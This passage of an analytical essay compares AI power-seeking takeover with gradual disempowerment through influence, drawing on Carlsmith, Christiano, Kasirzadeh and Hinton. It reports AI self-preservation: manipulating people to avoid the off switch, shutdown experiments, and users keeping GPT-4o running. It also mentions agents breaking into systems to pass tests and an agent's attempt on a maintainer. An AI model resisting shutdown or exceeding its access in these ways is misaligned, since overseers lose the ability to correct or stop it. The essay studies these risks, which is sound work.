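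That seems more likely than an outcome in which nobody has any power, at least if AI does what its owners want. It could still be a catastrophe for most people. It would partly support thesis B, because the harm would come through institutions, but much of the harm would result from what powerful people chose to do with AI.

Advisers also help only people who want to hear the truth. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2026 essay, argues that existing models of disempowerment assume a society that still thinks and functions well enough. The essay is a synthesis without new data, but the high ratings from Claude users who had adopted false beliefs give some reason for concern. Many such people might choose an adviser that agreed with them over one that didn't.

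### Comparing the routes

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) says the more familiar danger requires an AI that is better than the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives. The table below compares this danger with the two forms of influence that thesis B covers.

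| | AI seeks power and acts directly | Agent gets people to act for it | Society drifts out of people's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal needed** | One that great power would serve | Any task that a person could help with | No shared goal, since each system has its own proxy |
| **Horizon** | Long | As short as one conversation | Can be short for each system |
| **Persistence** | Must keep running until it can't be stopped | Until the person has acted | No single system has to last |
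| **Human cooperation** | Little, once it has enough access | From one mistake to years of help | Widespread and mostly willing |
| **Speed** | Possibly fast | Minutes to months | Years to decades |
| **Reversibility** | Very low if it succeeds | Depends on what the person does | High at first, then falling |
| **How easily people notice** | Hard before it acts, obvious afterwards | Easy if someone checks | Effects visible, but their meaning disputed |
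| **Evidence so far** | Theorems with strong assumptions, and agents that broke into real systems to pass a test | Mythos 5's failed attempt on the maintainer, and persuasion trials | Small measured effects of feeds and chatbots, and arguments from history |

The evidence in the bottom row is weakest where the predicted harm is greatest. The agents in the first column had no known plan to disempower anyone, and the feeds in the third have not taken control of a country. The evidence is most direct in the middle column, but that column describes a method more than an outcome, and the harm from the method depends on what the agent wants a person to do.

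### Which danger is greater

According to Thesis B, influence causes the *most serious* harm, but "most serious" can mean two things. If it means the worst possible outcome, the routes are roughly equal, because each could end with humanity permanently losing control of its future. A takeover might kill more people, but some versions of the drift also end with people unable to feed themselves.

If the greater danger is the one with the greater expected harm, the answer depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose everything of value counts as 100, a takeover has a 2% chance of destroying all of it, and a drift has a 10% chance of destroying 30. The expected losses are 2 for the takeover and 3 for the drift, so the drift is worse. If the drift would destroy only 15, its expected loss is 1.5 and the takeover is worse. People who disagree about which danger is greater may only be making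 different guesses.

Christiano guessed on the AXRP podcast (2021) that failure to align AI makes the future 10 or 20% worse in expectation. He allowed for the chance that alignment succeeds, and said the loss would be close to 100% if people definitely failed as badly as possible. His guess doesn't divide the loss between the whimper and the bang. It also doesn't show how bad gradual disempowerment would be, because Kulveit and colleagues think that could happen even with well-aligned systems.

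There is a good case that direct action is the greater danger. A takeover could happen quickly and leave nobody able to correct the mistake, whereas people would have time to respond to a drift over thirty years. An early takeover would also make the drift irrelevant. Hundreds of agents have already coordinated to break into a company's systems, so the skills needed for a takeover are developing faster than any measured effect of AI on people's politics.

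The case for ranking influence as the greater danger is that much less has to go wrong. A takeover requires an extremely capable system that has the wrong goals, pursues power and defeats everyone who tries to stop it, whereas a drift can happen with ordinary systems that do what their owners ask. Solving the technical problem of alignment would sharply reduce the chance of a takeover, but the companies in the profit table would still face the same choice. Influence can also weaken people's defences against every other danger, as it does in Kasirzadeh's scenario.

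Neither case is conclusive, and the remedies for the two kinds of risk overlap only partly. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh suggests strict central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against spreading nuclear weapons. For accumulative ones, she wants separate bodies to watch different parts of society and share what they find. Governments can do both, but a government with limited money and attention has to divide them between the two.

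### Where the routes join

A harm in one column of the table can also lead to a harm in another. Carlsmith lists persuasion among the abilities that would make an AI powerful, so a power-seeking system might begin by influencing people. Butterick, in *Domination*, thinks a dominant AI would use people as instruments because they are plentiful and easy to manipulate, and might keep them content by giving them things they like. He doesn't expect it to be very intelligent or to intend to dominate anyone, and all of this is speculation.

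Influence can also lead to direct action. AI may influence people's decisions to put AI in charge of warehouses, police departments or weapons systems. Once it is in charge, it no longer has to persuade anyone. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that the machines ignore it. That last step is direct action, but it is possible only because of decisions people made over many years. Whether someone blames a power-seeking AI or the gradual handover of control depends on whether they look at only the last step or the whole history.

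The two theses overlap most clearly in the case of the off switch, which works only if someone is willing to use it. In October 2023, an interviewer on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked Hinton why people couldn't simply turn off a malevolent system. He answered that such systems would be able to manipulate people because they would have learned from every novel ever written and from the works of Machiavelli. An AI with no control over its switch might still talk people out of pressing it.

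An AI may not need to try to influence people. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. In January 2026, the company announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Users campaigned again, but OpenAI retired it as planned.

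Nobody has shown that GPT-4o was trying to save itself. Some users preferred how it wrote, and others had become attached to a model that OpenAI had partly trained on users' approval. These users kept the model available for about six more months, which is more than any AI in the shutdown experiments achieved for itself. OpenAI still switched it off in February, which shows that a company could retire a model some people loved, at least when those people were few and a replacement was ready.

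Future defenders might be harder to refuse. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" made up of workers, suppliers and companies whose income depends on AI. They would have far more money and political influence than the users of an old chatbot. Christiano also expected many people to sympathise with AI systems if a conflict broke out. Such people might be protecting their jobs, their companions or a service their town relied on. Some might be right to do so, because switching off a system a hospital uses can also kill people.

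This kind of protection would be hard to detect by testing the AI. The coffee robot has a reason to resist only if it expects someone might switch it off. If it knows that its owner loves it and would never do that, it would pass a test that looks for such resistance, even if it were doing harm that nobody was willing to stop.
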